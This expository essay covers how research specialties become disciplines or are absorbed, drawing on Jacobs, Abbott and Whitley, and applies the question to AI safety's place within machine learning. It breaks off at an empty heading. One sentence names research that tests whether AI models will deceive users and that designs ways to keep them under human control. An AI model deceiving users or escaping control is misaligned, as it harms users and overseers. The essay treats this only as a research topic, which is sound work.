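# How new research specialties become disciplines or are absorbed, and what this means for AI safety

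## What turns a research specialty into a discipline?

Universities divide research into disciplines such as physics, history and sociology, and researchers in each discipline form smaller specialties around related problems. New specialties appear all the time, and a few grow into disciplines with their own departments, degrees and journals. Others stay inside the discipline where they began, and some lose their separate standing when an older discipline takes over their topics, methods or people. Sociologists of science have tried to explain these different outcomes. Their explanations are now relevant to AI safety, the research that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, because AI safety researchers work so closely with researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's leading AI models.

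### The basic terms

A discipline, such as sociology, is a branch of knowledge with its own journals and academic job market, and with departments and degrees at many universities. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs observes in *In Defense of Disciplines* (2013) that sociology departments have in recent decades mostly hired people with sociology degrees, although no law stops anyone else from practising sociology.

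A specialty is a group of researchers, usually within a larger discipline, who work on related problems and read and cite one another. Medical sociology, for example, is a specialty with its own section in the American Sociological Association. Any two hundred members can found a section, and Jacobs reports that there were 53 sections by 2011. Specialties are usually small. Björn Hammarfelt's article on disciplines in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization cites an early estimate of about 100 authors per specialty and later estimates of 250 to 600.

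A field is a research community of any size that judges its own members' work and has some permanence in universities. Demography, the study of populations, is a field but not a discipline. It has a scholarly association, peer-reviewed journals and regular meetings, but Jacobs found no undergraduate degrees in it in the United States, no stand-alone departments and only a handful of doctoral programmes. Demographers therefore look for jobs in departments of sociology, economics or public health, or at the Census Bureau.

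An interdiscipline is a field formed across several disciplines, often around a shared problem. Its members usually keep ties to the disciplines that trained them. Some scholars have long classed biochemistry, which applies chemistry to living things, as an interdiscipline.

Scholars have not agreed on when a specialty becomes a discipline. *Scientific Disciplines* (Kreutzer, 2025) repeats five markers that the German sociologist Rudolf Stichweh proposed in 1979: a network of researchers who communicate with one another, a literature they can cite without explaining it, typical questions, accepted methods, and a career path for newcomers. *What Are Academic Disciplines?* (Krishnan, 2009) lists six. Five concern ideas (an object of study, specialist knowledge, theories, terminology and methods), and the sixth is an institutional presence in taught subjects, departments and professional associations.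 Krishnan suspects that the sixth matters most, because without it a discipline cannot train its next generation. He points out that English literature is treated as a discipline even though it has no unifying theory or method and no stable object of study.

Translational science, whose researchers try to turn basic biomedical findings into treatments, grew large without becoming a discipline, in Jacobs's view. By the early 2010s it had journals, societies and, at the University of Pennsylvania, an institute with more than eight hundred investigators in a new $370 million complex. One of the societies called it a discipline, but Jacobs could find no department, doctoral programme or undergraduate degree in it.

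Jacobs defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field that has a degree-granting department in a large number of colleges and universities. In 2009, 1,039 American institutions offered a bachelor's degree in sociology and only 119 offered one in astronomy or astrophysics, so by this measure astronomy is less established than sociology, despite its age and prestige. Hammarfelt objects that Jacobs gives no cut-off, and asks whether classical languages would stop being a discipline if enough universities dropped them. This is a fair objection to a yes-or-no definition, but it matters less if fields can be more or less established as disciplines, which is how Jacobs mostly uses the idea.

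### Why disciplines in their present form are recent

The word "discipline" is much older than the institution it now describes. Medieval teachers used the Latin *disciplina* for knowledge arranged for instruction, and well into the eighteenth century a discipline was mainly a store of existing knowledge. Careers did not yet follow disciplines. Around 1750 a professor at a German university could move up from a chair in the philosophical faculty to an unrelated one in medicine. The reformed German universities of the early nineteenth century tied posts to specialised research, and from about 1850 German scholars regularly made careers by moving between universities within the same subject.

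American colleges adopted specialised teaching later. *Why Does the U.S. Have the Best Research Universities?* (MacLeod and Urquiola, 2020) describes small denominational colleges with little use for specialists. One teacher at Williams covered rhetoric, English literature, aesthetics and political economy, and in 1802 Yale recruited Benjamin Silliman to teach chemistry, which he had never studied. Then two new universities, Cornell (1865) and Johns Hopkins (1876), showed that specialised and advanced teaching could attract students, and Harvard and Columbia responded by creating specialised departments and graduate schools. Natural philosophy split into astronomy, biology, chemistry and physics, while political economy split into economics, political science and sociology. Historians founded a national association in 1884, and economists followed in 1885. This chronology fits that of Louis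 Menand, a historian of American intellectual life, who dates the American disciplines to 1870–1915.

MacLeod and Urquiola explain the change as a solution to a measurement problem. A university that wants research has to reward good researchers, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a chemist who signs every paper from her laboratory has produced more than an economist who writes alone. Comparing chemists with other chemists is easier, and specialised societies and journals supply much of the evidence. Charles Eliot recalled that when he became president of Harvard in 1869, he had no guide to finding people who could teach at an advanced level. By 1885 he could get some help from the proceedings of the scientific societies. In effect, universities had begun to rely on a national body of specialists to tell them whom to hire.

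Jacobs dates disciplines in their current form even later, to the Second World War at the earliest. He and Menand differ mostly because they are counting different things. The framework of departments dates from the decades around 1900, but the departments stayed small until the post-war expansion. In 1936, just under half of the American colleges and universities with a separate sociology department employed only one sociologist in it, and the largest sociology department in the country had ten professors. University departments of economics and mathematics averaged three. A lone professor had to teach the whole subject and had no colleague in the department to argue with.

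### How a discipline renews itself

A modern discipline sustains itself through undergraduate teaching and academic hiring. Undergraduates choose a major, and universities justify teaching posts by the number of students in it. The posts belong to a department, whose members prefer to hire people with doctorates in their own subject. Those candidates come from departments of the same name at other universities, where professors are already training the next ones. Andrew Abbott, a sociologist of professions and disciplines, calls this dual institutionalisation, because the discipline is established both in local departments and in a national job market.

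Stephen Turner, another theorist whom Jacobs discusses, likens disciplines to cartels because they shut out job-seekers they did not train. Jacobs accepts much of this and asks how anyone starts such a cartel. Advocates of a new subject must persuade colleges across the country to adopt it, and few colleges will build a department around something narrow. Disciplines therefore tend to be broad, which is why sociology has departments while demography, gerontology and social network analysis mostly do not. A discipline's members must also keep making the case for it, because deans look at enrolments and grants, and colleagues from other departments sit on promotion committees.

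Physics illustrates what happens when one part of the loop weakens. In a sample of 383 American institutions, Jacobs found that 70 percent offered a bachelor's degree in physics but only 45 percent had a stand-alone physics department. Elsewhere, physicists shared a department, most often with astronomers. He attributes this to low student numbers, which the subject's scientific reputation does not offset.

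Some disciplines are stricter than others about requiring professors to have trained in the field. Hammarfelt contrasts history, where a professor needs the right doctoral training, with economics, where the ability to publish in economics journals can be enough.

### A practical test of field status

Hardly any young field comes near a thousand degree programmes, so anyone who wants to know whether one has arrived needs a lower bar. The management scholars Donald Hambrick and Ming-Jer Chen, who studied how strategic management won its place in business schools, proposed one. A field has arrived, on their test, when many major universities

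- reserve posts for its members,
- grant those members tenure, meaning a permanent appointment,
- ask them to judge tenure cases, and
- let them supervise doctoral students.

Universities closely control whether a field gets reserved posts, tenure, a say in tenure cases and the right to supervise doctoral students. With a reserved post, a field's members need not compete for the job against candidates from an older discipline. Tenure commits the university to employing someone for decades. Members who judge tenure cases apply their own standards to other people's careers, and those who supervise doctoral students train successors. A field with all four powers is close to autonomous, meaning that it can decide whom universities hire, what students learn and which work counts as good.

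The test doesn't require journals or conferences, which are comparatively easy to start. It also differs from Jacobs's view in not requiring undergraduates or a separate department, so a field can pass while remaining inside a larger school, as strategic management does. Applying the test takes some judgement because it doesn't define "many" or "major" numerically. The requirement of reserved posts is probably the hardest to check from outside. For example, a sociology department may give a demographer tenure and doctoral students because she is a good sociologist, then replace her with a criminologist when she retires.

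### Four possible outcomes

Communications achieved something like autonomy as a field. Its early teachers held degrees in other subjects, because few people had doctorates in communications. Bachelor's degrees in the subject rose from just over 10,000 in 1971 to nearly 77,000 in 2008. The programmes began to train their own PhDs and then hire them, and by 2004, Jacobs reports, nearly 70 percent of their faculty had a doctorate in communications. Sociologists had helped lay the field's foundations, but its students now learn sociologists' newer ideas only if teachers trained in communications take them up.

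Other fields survive at the margin, with members and some courses but very little control over who is hired for academic posts. Arabic was in this position in American universities when Jacobs surveyed them. Only 13 institutions offered a bachelor's degree in it in 2009, and only one doctorate was awarded nationwide in 2011. With so few doctorates, universities could not have required one for their Arabic posts. These figures are not evidence that Arabic is a minor language or that its scholars do poor work.

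Absorption happens when an established discipline takes over a newer field's topics, methods or people, so that the newer field loses its separate standing. It can be shallow. Hammarfelt recounts Kurt Danziger's history of psychology, in which psychologists annexed areas such as personality and motivation to which their discipline had contributed little. Danziger thought it much easier to annex such areas institutionally than to assimilate them intellectually, and blamed the annexations for psychology's fragmentation. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin suggested that a discipline's theories may survive in a new organisational setting when its own institutions are under threat, so absorption need not end a field's ideas. The researchers may even gain if the larger discipline has more jobs to offer, though they lose their separate say over posts and standards.

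A specialty can also remain between established fields for a long time, as biochemistry has. In 2010, 463 American colleges and universities granted bachelor's degrees in biochemistry, which suggests a discipline. Yet of the 147 institutions in Jacobs's sample that offered the degree, only 21 percent had a stand-alone biochemistry department. More often, biochemists shared a department with chemists, or the chemistry department awarded the degree. Jacobs concludes that biochemistry is in some ways a full discipline and in others still a specialty of chemistry and biology, and he expects ecology to end up in a similar position.

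These positions do not rank fields by their intellectual contributions. Jacobs calls the contributions of biochemistry indisputable, and its researchers made them largely without departments of their own. A field's position can also change. Communications began as an interdiscipline, and physics has lost independent departments at many colleges.

### Machine learning and AI safety

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. A procedure adjusts a system's internal numbers until its outputs improve, whereas earlier programmers wrote the rules by hand. Computer science is an established discipline, with bachelor's degrees at 601 American institutions in 2009, and machine learning has become a very large part of it. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of safety and ethics research in AI,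 counted the papers accepted at four of the largest: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. Its counts add up to 5,279 papers in 2020 and 15,501 in 2025.

AI safety is research that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. For example, researchers test whether a model will deceive its users, examine models' internals to find what causes their behavior, and design ways to keep models under human control. People disagree about how much else the term covers.

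Much AI safety research consists of machine learning experiments. Most young fields borrow methods, but AI safety researchers also share venues and employers with machine learning researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines how researchers in AI safety and AI ethics collaborate, using data from twelve conferences. Four are general machine learning conferences and five are for research on language. The three specialist conferences, none of which has "safety" in its name, cover AI ethics and society; fairness, accountability and transparency; and secure and trustworthy machine learning.

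AI safety could grow very large while machine learning reviewers still judge its papers and computer science departments still decide which of its researchers get posts. By Hambrick and Chen's test, it would then have grown without gaining the status of a field. But the test only partly fits AI safety, because Hambrick and Chen wrote it for fields whose members make their careers in universities. Many AI safety researchers work for companies, which hire and promote by their own rules and do not grant tenure.

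## Why do disciplines usually outlast interdisciplinary fields, according to Andrew Abbott?

American universities have had interdisciplinary research for about as long as they have had disciplines, yet their main arts and science departments have much the same names as a century ago. Andrew Abbott gives an organisational reason, that disciplines control both local departments and a national job market, and an intellectual one, that their members can apply what they know to different problems. He developed much of the intellectual argument in a study of professions such as law and medicine, and later extended it to universities.

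### How professions compete for work

According to his curriculum vitae, Abbott spent five years in the 1970s doing research for a state mental hospital in Illinois, and then wrote his doctoral thesis on the rise of American psychiatry. Many sociologists at the time expected every profession to pass through the same stages: first a school, then an association, examinations, a licence and a code of ethics. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998), Abbott compares this idea to an escalator on which librarians had been waiting for a century, and says that no such escalator exists. He thinks an occupation's fate depends much more on what work it controls and who else wants that work.

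In *The System of Professions* (1988), which draws on cases from England, France and the United States, Abbott calls a group's recognised control over a kind of work its jurisdiction. The group needs recognition from three audiences. In the workplace, colleagues and clients decide who actually does the work. The public has a view of who should do it, for instance that doctors should treat the sick. Legislatures and courts can make the group's control legally enforceable by restricting the work to licence holders.

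These audiences can disagree. For *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), Abbott studied complaints about unqualified legal practice in England and two American states. American lawyers were proud of the treaties their national association had signed with rival occupations, including collection agencies in 1937 and accountants in 1944. Abbott concluded that the treaties dealt largely with legal and public claims and had little to do with what happened at work. The other occupations had ignored earlier state-level agreements, and lawyers in New York and Pennsylvania had to keep reopening talks with bankers.

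A contest over work can end in several kinds of settlement:

- Full control: one group does the work and can keep others out, as surgeons do with surgery.
- Subordination: one group works under another's direction, as nurses have traditionally worked under doctors.
- Division of labour: two groups split the work. Lawyers and accountants fought over who could advise clients on the new American income tax, and Abbott calls the result in the 1920s a draw.
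- Advisory role: one group advises on work that another controls. A psychiatrist may testify about a defendant's state of mind, but the court decides the case.

A group sometimes takes over a problem by arguing that it is really a case of something the group already treats, which Abbott calls reduction. American psychiatrists began in mental hospitals, and in the first twenty years of the twentieth century they took over outpatients whom neurologists had been treating. They also competed with the clergy, who counselled people about their personal troubles. If a congregation comes to see lasting misery as an illness, its minister begins to seem unqualified to treat it. Some psychiatrists went further and proposed turning the whole criminal justice system into a mental health system.

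### Why abstraction helps

Reduction depends on abstract knowledge. A hospital ward attendant may be very good at calming patients, but this skill gives him no grounds for claiming authority over shoplifters. A psychiatrist with a general theory of mental illness can at least make that claim. According to Furness's 2019 review of the book, Abbott makes this part of his definition of a profession, since he thinks many occupations fight over turf but only professions use abstract knowledge to annex new areas.

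Abstraction also helps a group defend its work against rivals. When librarians reduced cataloguing to written rules, the work passed to clerical staff, and the librarians needed other expertise to justify their position. But Abbott doesn't think more abstraction is always better, because a group needs just enough to hold off its actual rivals.

Researchers also compete for problems, although they have much less power to exclude one another. Jacobs recounts that in 1969 the psychologist Stanley Milgram wrote about the small-world problem, the question of how many acquaintances it takes to link two strangers. Milgram was pleased that no discipline had claimed it yet. City planners, historians, political scientists and others all felt free to discuss it, and he hoped none of them would put up "no trespassing" notices.

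Economists' work on crime is a good example of reduction, although it is not one of Abbott's. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people making a choice. In the simplest version, a person steals if the gain is larger than the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost. A theft worth $500 pays if the thief faces a one in ten chance of a $3,000 fine, because the expected cost is only $300. This made crime a problem about incentives, which economists already knew how to study. But criminologists kept their own programmes and journals, which shows that a discipline can successfully redescribe a problem and still have only a share of it.

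Overlaps like this are common partly because disciplines are defined in different ways. In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), Abbott describes economics as organised mainly around a theory of how people choose, political science around power, and anthropology around the method of observing a community first-hand over a long period. Researchers from all three can study the same village without seeing each other's work as a substitute for their own.

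### Why one university cannot easily abolish a discipline

In the same book, Abbott argues that dual institutionalisation protects a discipline against the decisions of any single university. Suppose a university closes its sociology department and moves the professors into a new institute for urban problems. Undergraduates who want to major in sociology will apply elsewhere. The institute's doctoral students will graduate with an unfamiliar degree, and sociology departments at other universities will tend to prefer candidates with doctorates in sociology. Ambitious professors will expect this and look for posts in sociology departments elsewhere.

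Meanwhile, the other sociology departments go on training and hiring one another's graduates. The discipline survives with one department fewer, and most of the harm falls on the university that tried to do without it. A university can close a weak department, and some do, but it can't change the job market its graduates enter on its own.

The same arrangement hinders a new field. If only one university creates a department for it, graduates can find work as specialists only in that department. To be hired elsewhere, they have to persuade an older department that they are really economists or biologists. Their supervisors know this and may steer them towards safer topics. Professors in the new department have nowhere to move either, so they can't use an outside offer to bargain for a higher salary or another post.

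Members of a national network without departments can hold conferences, edit journals and recommend one another's students, but, like demographers, they don't control any academic posts. A new field therefore needs departments and a job market at roughly the same time, and each is hard to build without the other. No university wants to create the first department, since a department is much more useful to its students once other universities have similar ones.

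The existing disciplines formed under unusual conditions, according to a 2014 seminar summary of Abbott's chapter "The Context of Disciplines". America had many universities and no central authority over them. The number of academic jobs was growing at a rate that Abbott thinks has not recurred. Professions were also beginning to require a degree before professional training, which brought in students. The founders of economics or sociology could fill new posts instead of having to take them from other fields, as the founders of later fields usually do.

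Eric Lybeck, a sociologist who has tried to combine Abbott's work on professions with his work on disciplines, adds that professors build reputations with foundations and research agencies as well as with their departments and disciplines. He attributes part of early American sociology's international advantage to funders who insisted on budgets, targets and progress reports. A foundation can support researchers in a new field before any university has created a post for them. But a grant normally ends after a few years, and a department with undergraduates to teach has a more dependable claim on a university's budget.

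### Why knowledge about one problem is at a disadvantage

Dual institutionalisation explains why established disciplines are hard to remove. It doesn't fully explain why interdisciplinary fields so rarely become disciplines, since a popular field might in principle persuade many universities to act together. Abbott also points to the kind of knowledge these fields produce. Many of them form around a problem, such as poverty or a region of the world, and he calls their knowledge problem-driven. He argues that disciplines have problem-portable knowledge, which is abstract enough to be useful on many problems.

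An economist who has used Becker's model on burglary, for example, can use it on tax evasion by changing the numbers. A specialist in burglary knows far more about burglars, including how they choose houses and where they sell what they take. That knowledge may be more useful to the police, but little of it helps with tax evasion.

Portable knowledge is an advantage because, as Abbott writes, problems have their own life cycle. When funders and students lose interest in one problem, an economist can move to another and remain an economist, but a department devoted to the old problem has to find a new reason to exist. There are also far more problems than a university could have departments. A university that gave each problem its own staff and degree would constantly have to reorganise.

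Interdisciplinary fields also have to share their problems with the disciplines while interest is high. Jacobs describes how psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists and economists have worked on education, alongside professors in schools of education. The sociologist Raymond Mack admitted in 1969, with some embarrassment, that social scientists tended to go where the funding was, and gave medical sociology and the study of poverty as examples. A field that succeeds in making its problem important therefore attracts competitors who have more secure jobs and can leave if the money runs out.

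Abbott concludes that problem-based knowledge is "insufficiently abstract to survive in competition with problem-portable knowledge". He still expects interdisciplinary research to continue, since new problems keep appearing and people from several disciplines keep gathering around them. He describes the result as stable disciplines surrounded by a "perpetual hazy buzz of interdisciplinarity", in which particular fields come and go. On his account, a field could do excellent work on its problem and still lose its posts.

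Abbott's general claim is open to doubt because he supports it with history and argument but does not count how many problem-based fields have failed. It is also hard to measure how abstract a body of knowledge is without looking at what became of it. If we conclude that a field's knowledge must have been portable because the field survived, the theory can't be proved wrong.

Schools of education are hard to explain with Abbott's theory because they have lasted for generations on a single area of life, despite competition from at least five disciplines. They have a steady supply of students because school systems want trained teachers. Communications has also survived, and it has a large undergraduate major. Fields like these may not need to win the intellectual contest that Abbott describes. They can survive on student demand, as long as universities hire graduates of those fields to teach.

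### How disciplines contain their own disputes

Disciplines can survive long internal disagreements. Sociologists, for example, have argued for generations about whether to study society by counting or by interpreting what people say and do. Abbott thinks such disputes are fractal, meaning that the same division appears again at every level, like the branches of a tree that look like smaller trees.

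Social researchers can be divided into two camps, quantitative and qualitative. The quantitative camp includes people who fit statistical models to large surveys and people who compare the order of events in individual careers. The qualitative camp includes people who sort interview transcripts into categories and tabulate them, and people who spend a year in one neighbourhood and write about what they saw. In each camp, one group is more quantitative than the other. Dividing both camps this way gives four positions, and dividing again gives eight.

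The labels therefore depend on who is being compared with whom. A sociologist who tabulates interviews looks qualitative to a survey statistician and quantitative to an ethnographer. People can agree that they favour "qualitative" work and still want to hire quite different candidates.

Now suppose the quantitative camp wins. Its members get most of the new posts and control the main journals, and the qualitative camp has few students. The losing camp's topic, how people understand their own lives, is still interesting, so someone in the winning camp designs a survey about it. Others join her, and they soon form a recognisable group who complain that their colleagues' models leave out meaning. The old division has reappeared among the winners, who have revived the losers' topic, often under a new name and without hiring the losers.

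Abbott traces such patterns in research on stress and in the history of the idea of social construction, the view that people create much of what they take to be natural or given. He concludes that social scientists often rediscover old ideas when they believe they are making progress. This helps explain why disciplines last. Departments and job titles stay the same while ideas circulate, because a department can contain both sides of an argument and students who rebel against their teachers can usually find a position within the discipline that suits them.

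After a discipline absorbs a specialty, the discipline's members may well take up the specialty's topic again, since they have reason to cover what the specialists used to cover. But those who do may not read the specialists' work or share their standards.

The fractal account persuasively describes how academics argue, but it is less useful for prediction, because almost any dispute can look like a division within a division if one chooses the two sides afterwards. Abbott also developed it for the social sciences, where old positions can return because nobody has conclusively refuted them, whereas a chemist is much less likely to revive a theory of combustion that experiments ruled out two centuries ago.

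### What happened to four copies

Universities and professions compete with outside groups as well as with their own kind. In "Linked Ecologies" (2005), Abbott treats universities, professions and politics as separate ecologies, meaning arenas in which many groups compete for a limited number of places. He calls a strategy that works in two arenas at once a hinge. His example is medical licensing in nineteenth-century New York and England, which was an issue both in the politics of the state and in the rivalry between kinds of doctor.

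Groups can also try to set up copies of themselves in another arena, which Abbott calls avatars. An occupation might sponsor a university department, or a discipline might create a profession outside the university. The people who staff the copy have to succeed by the rules of the place where they now work. A police officer who becomes a professor needs publications to get tenure, whatever the police department hoped he would teach. The four cases Abbott discusses turned out differently.

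Computer science gave the people who built and programmed computers a place in universities. Purdue University opened the first American computer science department in 1962. Professors there and elsewhere had to win respect from mathematicians and engineers, and they developed a theory of algorithms and computation that went well beyond what most employers needed. Computer science became a strong discipline of its own. But it never gained control of the occupation, and people can still work as programmers without a computer science degree.

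Criminal justice programmes multiplied after 1968, when the American federal government began paying for police officers to go to college. Many of the early teachers had worked in policing. Universities came to prefer teachers with doctorates, often in sociology, and research on crime grew relative to practical instruction. The programmes survived and now train their own doctoral students, but police forces have limited influence over what academics in the field study.

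Clinical psychology, by contrast, outgrew the discipline that produced it, at least within their shared association, the American Psychological Association. Academic psychologists helped to create a profession of therapists, with support after the Second World War from the Veterans Administration, which needed staff to treat former soldiers. Practitioners became so numerous in the association that a group of researchers left in 1988 and founded their own society.

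Applied economics also spread outwards, as economists took their methods into government agencies and consulting firms. By the 1970s and 1980s, they had replaced lawyers on many of the commissions that advised on regulation. These economists had usually trained in the same departments as academic economists and still used the same basic theory, so applied economics probably stayed closer to its original than the other three copies did.

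Four short case histories can't establish a rule, but they suggest that whoever founds a copy should not expect to keep control of it. A company or profession that pays for a university programme may find, twenty years later, that the professors care more about other professors' opinions than about its own.

### Is sociology an exception to Abbott's own theory?

Abbott took many of his examples from sociology, but the British sociologist John Holmwood argues that sociology fits the theory badly. If disciplines last because they have abstract, portable knowledge, sociology ought to have a recognisable core of theory that its members apply to one problem after another. But Abbott himself thinks that sociology can't exclude any topic, and he compares it to an inn on the Silk Road, troubled by rival gangs of theorists. To Holmwood, sociology as Abbott describes it looks like an interdisciplinary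 field with its own departments.

In *Sociology's misfortune* (2010), Holmwood connects these internal features with outside pressure from British government audits of university research. He argues that the way sociology is organised made it more exposed to these audits than other social sciences. Abbott's earlier work gives some reason to take this argument seriously. In *Metrics and comparison in a generative AI-infused university*, Carrigan (2023) cites a passage in *The System of Professions* on the danger of results that outsiders can easily measure. Once outsiders can judge the work, the profession begins to lose control over it.

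The criminologist Richard Rosenfeld disagreed that sociology was in trouble, replying in *Sociology* (2010) that students still wanted to study it and universities were still hiring, even in its more critical areas such as race, gender and inequality. He also pointed out that some of the pressure to be useful came from left-wing social movements. He was defending sociology's position in universities, and one can accept his reply while agreeing with Holmwood that the discipline has no intellectual core.

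Lybeck argues, on historical grounds, that sociology is fragmented and lacks a core because it has no jurisdiction outside the university. Economists advise governments and psychologists treat patients, but neither the public nor the law regards any comparable work as belonging to sociologists. Lybeck calls this "ajurisdiction". In his view, work outside the university tends to unify a discipline because practitioners need shared theories and methods. Without such work, sociology became a "remainder discipline", which studies whatever neighbouring disciplines leave over.

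He traces the condition to choices and events in the first half of the twentieth century. When professors at the University of Chicago split up political economy, sociology took many of the topics that economics and political science did not cover. Sociology later had chances to gain practical work. Yale's law school brought in two sociologists, Dorothy Swaine Thomas and Emma Corstvet, to help study business failures and compensation for victims of car accidents, but they were unhappy with lawyers who distorted the numbers to support reform. When the Roosevelt administration expanded the federal government in the 1930s, sociologists were among the last to take the new jobs, partly because they were busy establishing their subject as a rigorous science.

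Lybeck presents this as an illustration of his concept, not proof. A proper test would compare sociology in detail with a discipline such as economics, but he leaves that comparison mostly implicit. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since governments may have consulted economists more often because economists already agreed with one another.

Even so, the exchange helps to separate the two sides of Abbott's theory, organisational advantages and portable knowledge. Sociology has kept its departments, undergraduate major and job market for about a century. If Holmwood and Lybeck are right about its weaknesses, organisational advantages can keep a discipline alive without much help from portable knowledge. Portability may matter more when a field is trying to get its first posts and has to convince universities that it will be useful for a long time. Once the posts exist, teaching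 and hiring can sustain them.

### How far the theory travels

Abbott's account of jurisdiction has worked fairly well in different countries, perhaps because he built it from comparisons between countries. His study of unqualified legal practice found that American lawyers lost work mainly to corporations and English lawyers mainly to the state. In *Ecologies of boundaries*, Blok, Lindstrøm and colleagues (2019) used his linked ecologies framework to compare three emerging professions in Denmark. The same researchers had argued in *Trans-local professional projects* (2018) that the framework needed adjusting for contests that cross local and national borders.

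Dual institutionalisation is more closely tied to American conditions. Brint and colleagues (2012), in *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields*, follow Abbott in describing discipline-based departments as an American invention that spread only slowly to Europe and Asia. Lybeck finds that the German university in Strassburg, which American university presidents visited and admired, had something close to a system of departments earlier. But the American combination of many independent universities and a large undergraduate major in each discipline is still unusual. Where a ministry controls posts nationwide, it could in principle create or abolish a subject everywhere at once, and a new field would need to persuade only the ministry.

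The theory is also limited in what it can predict in any country. Furness, who recommends it to librarians and other information professionals, concludes that it can show where groups are likely to compete but not which will win. Abbott names many influences on the outcome but gives no way to weigh them against one another. Someone applying the theory to the study of crime in 1968 could have foreseen that economists would take an interest, but not that criminologists would keep their programmes.

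Research outside universities is even harder to fit into Abbott's account. In 1998 he warned librarians that organisations, as well as people, can hold expertise, and that outsiders often control those organisations. A skyscraper is too complex for one architect to design, so architects work in large firms, which have to make money. Similarly, much AI safety research takes place inside companies that build AI models. A company can set up a safety team in a few months and close it just as quickly. To set one up, it does not have to wait for other employers to recognise the subject or have undergraduates to justify the posts.

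## What gives a field control over its own research, according to Richard Whitley?

Abbott's theory is built on departments and degrees, so it leaves out much of what controls research inside companies. Richard Whitley, a sociologist at Manchester Business School, offers a more general theory in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984, second edition 2000). In his account, a field has much more control over its own research when researchers' careers depend mostly on the approval of their peers than when they depend mostly on satisfying an employer or a funder.

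### Working for a reputation

Whitley studies sciences as work organisations, as one might study hospitals or building firms. *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (Foss, 2007) traces this approach to contingency theory, which holds that the right structure for an organisation depends on its circumstances. *Changes in the social and intellectual organisation of the sciences* (Whitley, 1977) had already proposed that sociologists find out which social arrangements lead to which kinds of knowledge.

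Research differs from most work in that employers rely on other specialists to judge it. Harty and Shove (2004), in *Disciplines and their dynamics*, note that research is also unusual in Whitley's account because researchers have to produce something new that their colleagues can use. A chemist who repeats a well-known experiment earns little credit, and so does one whose results have no connection to other chemists' work.

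Researchers who manage both earn a reputation among their colleagues. Whitley calls a field a reputational work organisation when that reputation brings jobs, grants and equipment. He distinguishes such fields from disciplines, which are more closely tied to universities and their teaching.

Such a field need not follow the natural divisions of its subject. Birger Hjørland observes in *Social organization of knowledge* (2007) that chemists often group themselves by what they use chemistry for, and rarely by the periodic table.

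### Three conditions for a separate field

Whitley thinks a group of researchers needs three things before it can control its own research. Reputation in the group must determine who gets rewards that people want, above all jobs. The group must set its own standards of skill for judging who is competent. It also needs its own objects of study and its own language for describing them, which let members compare results and make it hard for outsiders to judge the work.

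Pure mathematicians meet all three conditions. They largely decide who gets posts in mathematics, they agree on what a valid proof is, and hardly anyone else can read their papers. Demographers don't meet the first condition because they don't control academic posts. The management scholar Barry Mitnick later drew on Whitley to list features for judging fields in business schools.

### How much researchers need one another

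Fields that meet the conditions can still differ greatly, and Whitley compares them by two measures. The first is mutual dependence, which has two forms.

Functional dependence is the extent to which researchers must use their colleagues' methods and results to get their own work accepted. A biologist who reports a new gene has to use standard laboratory techniques and describe the gene in a way other biologists can check. But a literary critic can write a respected book on Dickens while ignoring most other books on Dickens.

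Strategic dependence is the extent to which researchers must persuade colleagues that their problem is important. It is very high in particle physics, where hundreds of people share one accelerator and can't each choose what to look for. A historian can study a single village with little more than time and access to a library, and doesn't have to persuade colleagues that the subject is important until the book is finished.

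Whitley's second measure, task uncertainty, also has two forms. Technical uncertainty is high when researchers can't predict what their methods will produce, or can't agree on what a result means. Strategic uncertainty is high when they disagree about which problems matter. Cancer laboratories, for example, may have fairly low technical uncertainty because they use the same standard test to see whether a compound kills tumour cells, but high strategic uncertainty because they disagree about which of many possible causes to prioritise.

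Harty and Shove explain that strategic uncertainty tends to rise when researchers can get money from many sources and write for many audiences. A scientist whose proposal fails with one funder can take it to another with different priorities, so nobody forces the field to agree on goals.

### Sixteen combinations and seven types

Each of the four measures can be high or low, which gives sixteen combinations. Whitley considers nine of them unlikely to last. In eight of these, functional dependence and technical uncertainty are both high or both low, but the two usually move in opposite directions because researchers can build on one another's results only if they can trust and interpret them. The ninth is a field with unpredictable results whose members agree on their goals even though none of them has to persuade anyone, so the agreement has no obvious source.

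Seven types remain. Their names are clumsy, but the pattern behind them is simple.

| Type | Must build on colleagues' results | Must persuade colleagues | Predictable results | Agreed goals | Whitley's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented adhocracy | Little | Little | No | No | Management studies, British sociology |
| Polycentric oligarchy | Little | Much | No | No | British social anthropology |
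| Partitioned bureaucracy | Little | Much | No | Yes | Economics in English-speaking countries |
| Professional adhocracy | Much | Little | Yes | No | Biomedical science, engineering, artificial intelligence |
| Polycentric profession | Much | Much | Yes | No | Mathematics in continental Europe |
| Technologically integrated bureaucracy | Much | Little | Yes | Yes | Twentieth-century chemistry |
| Conceptually integrated bureaucracy | Much | Much | Yes | Yes | Physics since 1945 |

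An adhocracy is an organisation in which people form temporary groups around tasks instead of working in a fixed hierarchy. In a fragmented adhocracy such as management studies, researchers borrow methods from several disciplines and often write in ordinary language, so outsiders can easily contribute and no group is strong enough to impose a standard. Rudy Hirschheim and Heinz Klein concluded in *Crisis in the IS Field?* (2003) that research on information systems, which examines how organisations use computers, was still a fragmented adhocracy.

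Post-war physics is nearly the opposite. Physicists largely agree on which questions are important because they share a body of theory, and they need one another's approval to get time on expensive machines. A small elite can therefore steer the whole field. As a group, physicists have a great deal of control over their research, although a young physicist with an unusual idea may have very little.

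In a professional adhocracy, researchers have standard skills but no common agenda. A laboratory that is good at growing human cells can take money from a cancer charity one year and a drug company the next. Its members have to show colleagues that they did the experiments properly, but they don't have to convince all of biomedicine that the topic matters. Whitley classified artificial intelligence as a professional adhocracy in 1984, when many of its researchers still wrote explicit rules for computers to follow.

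Whitley's scheme is more useful for comparing fields than for measuring them. Sociologists have found it difficult to turn his measures into survey questions, and rating a whole field "high" or "low" hides large differences within it. Harty and Shove also complain that he says little about how outside priorities change the content of research. His scheme can explain why a funder has influence over a field, but not which ideas the researchers will drop.

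### When outsiders control the rewards

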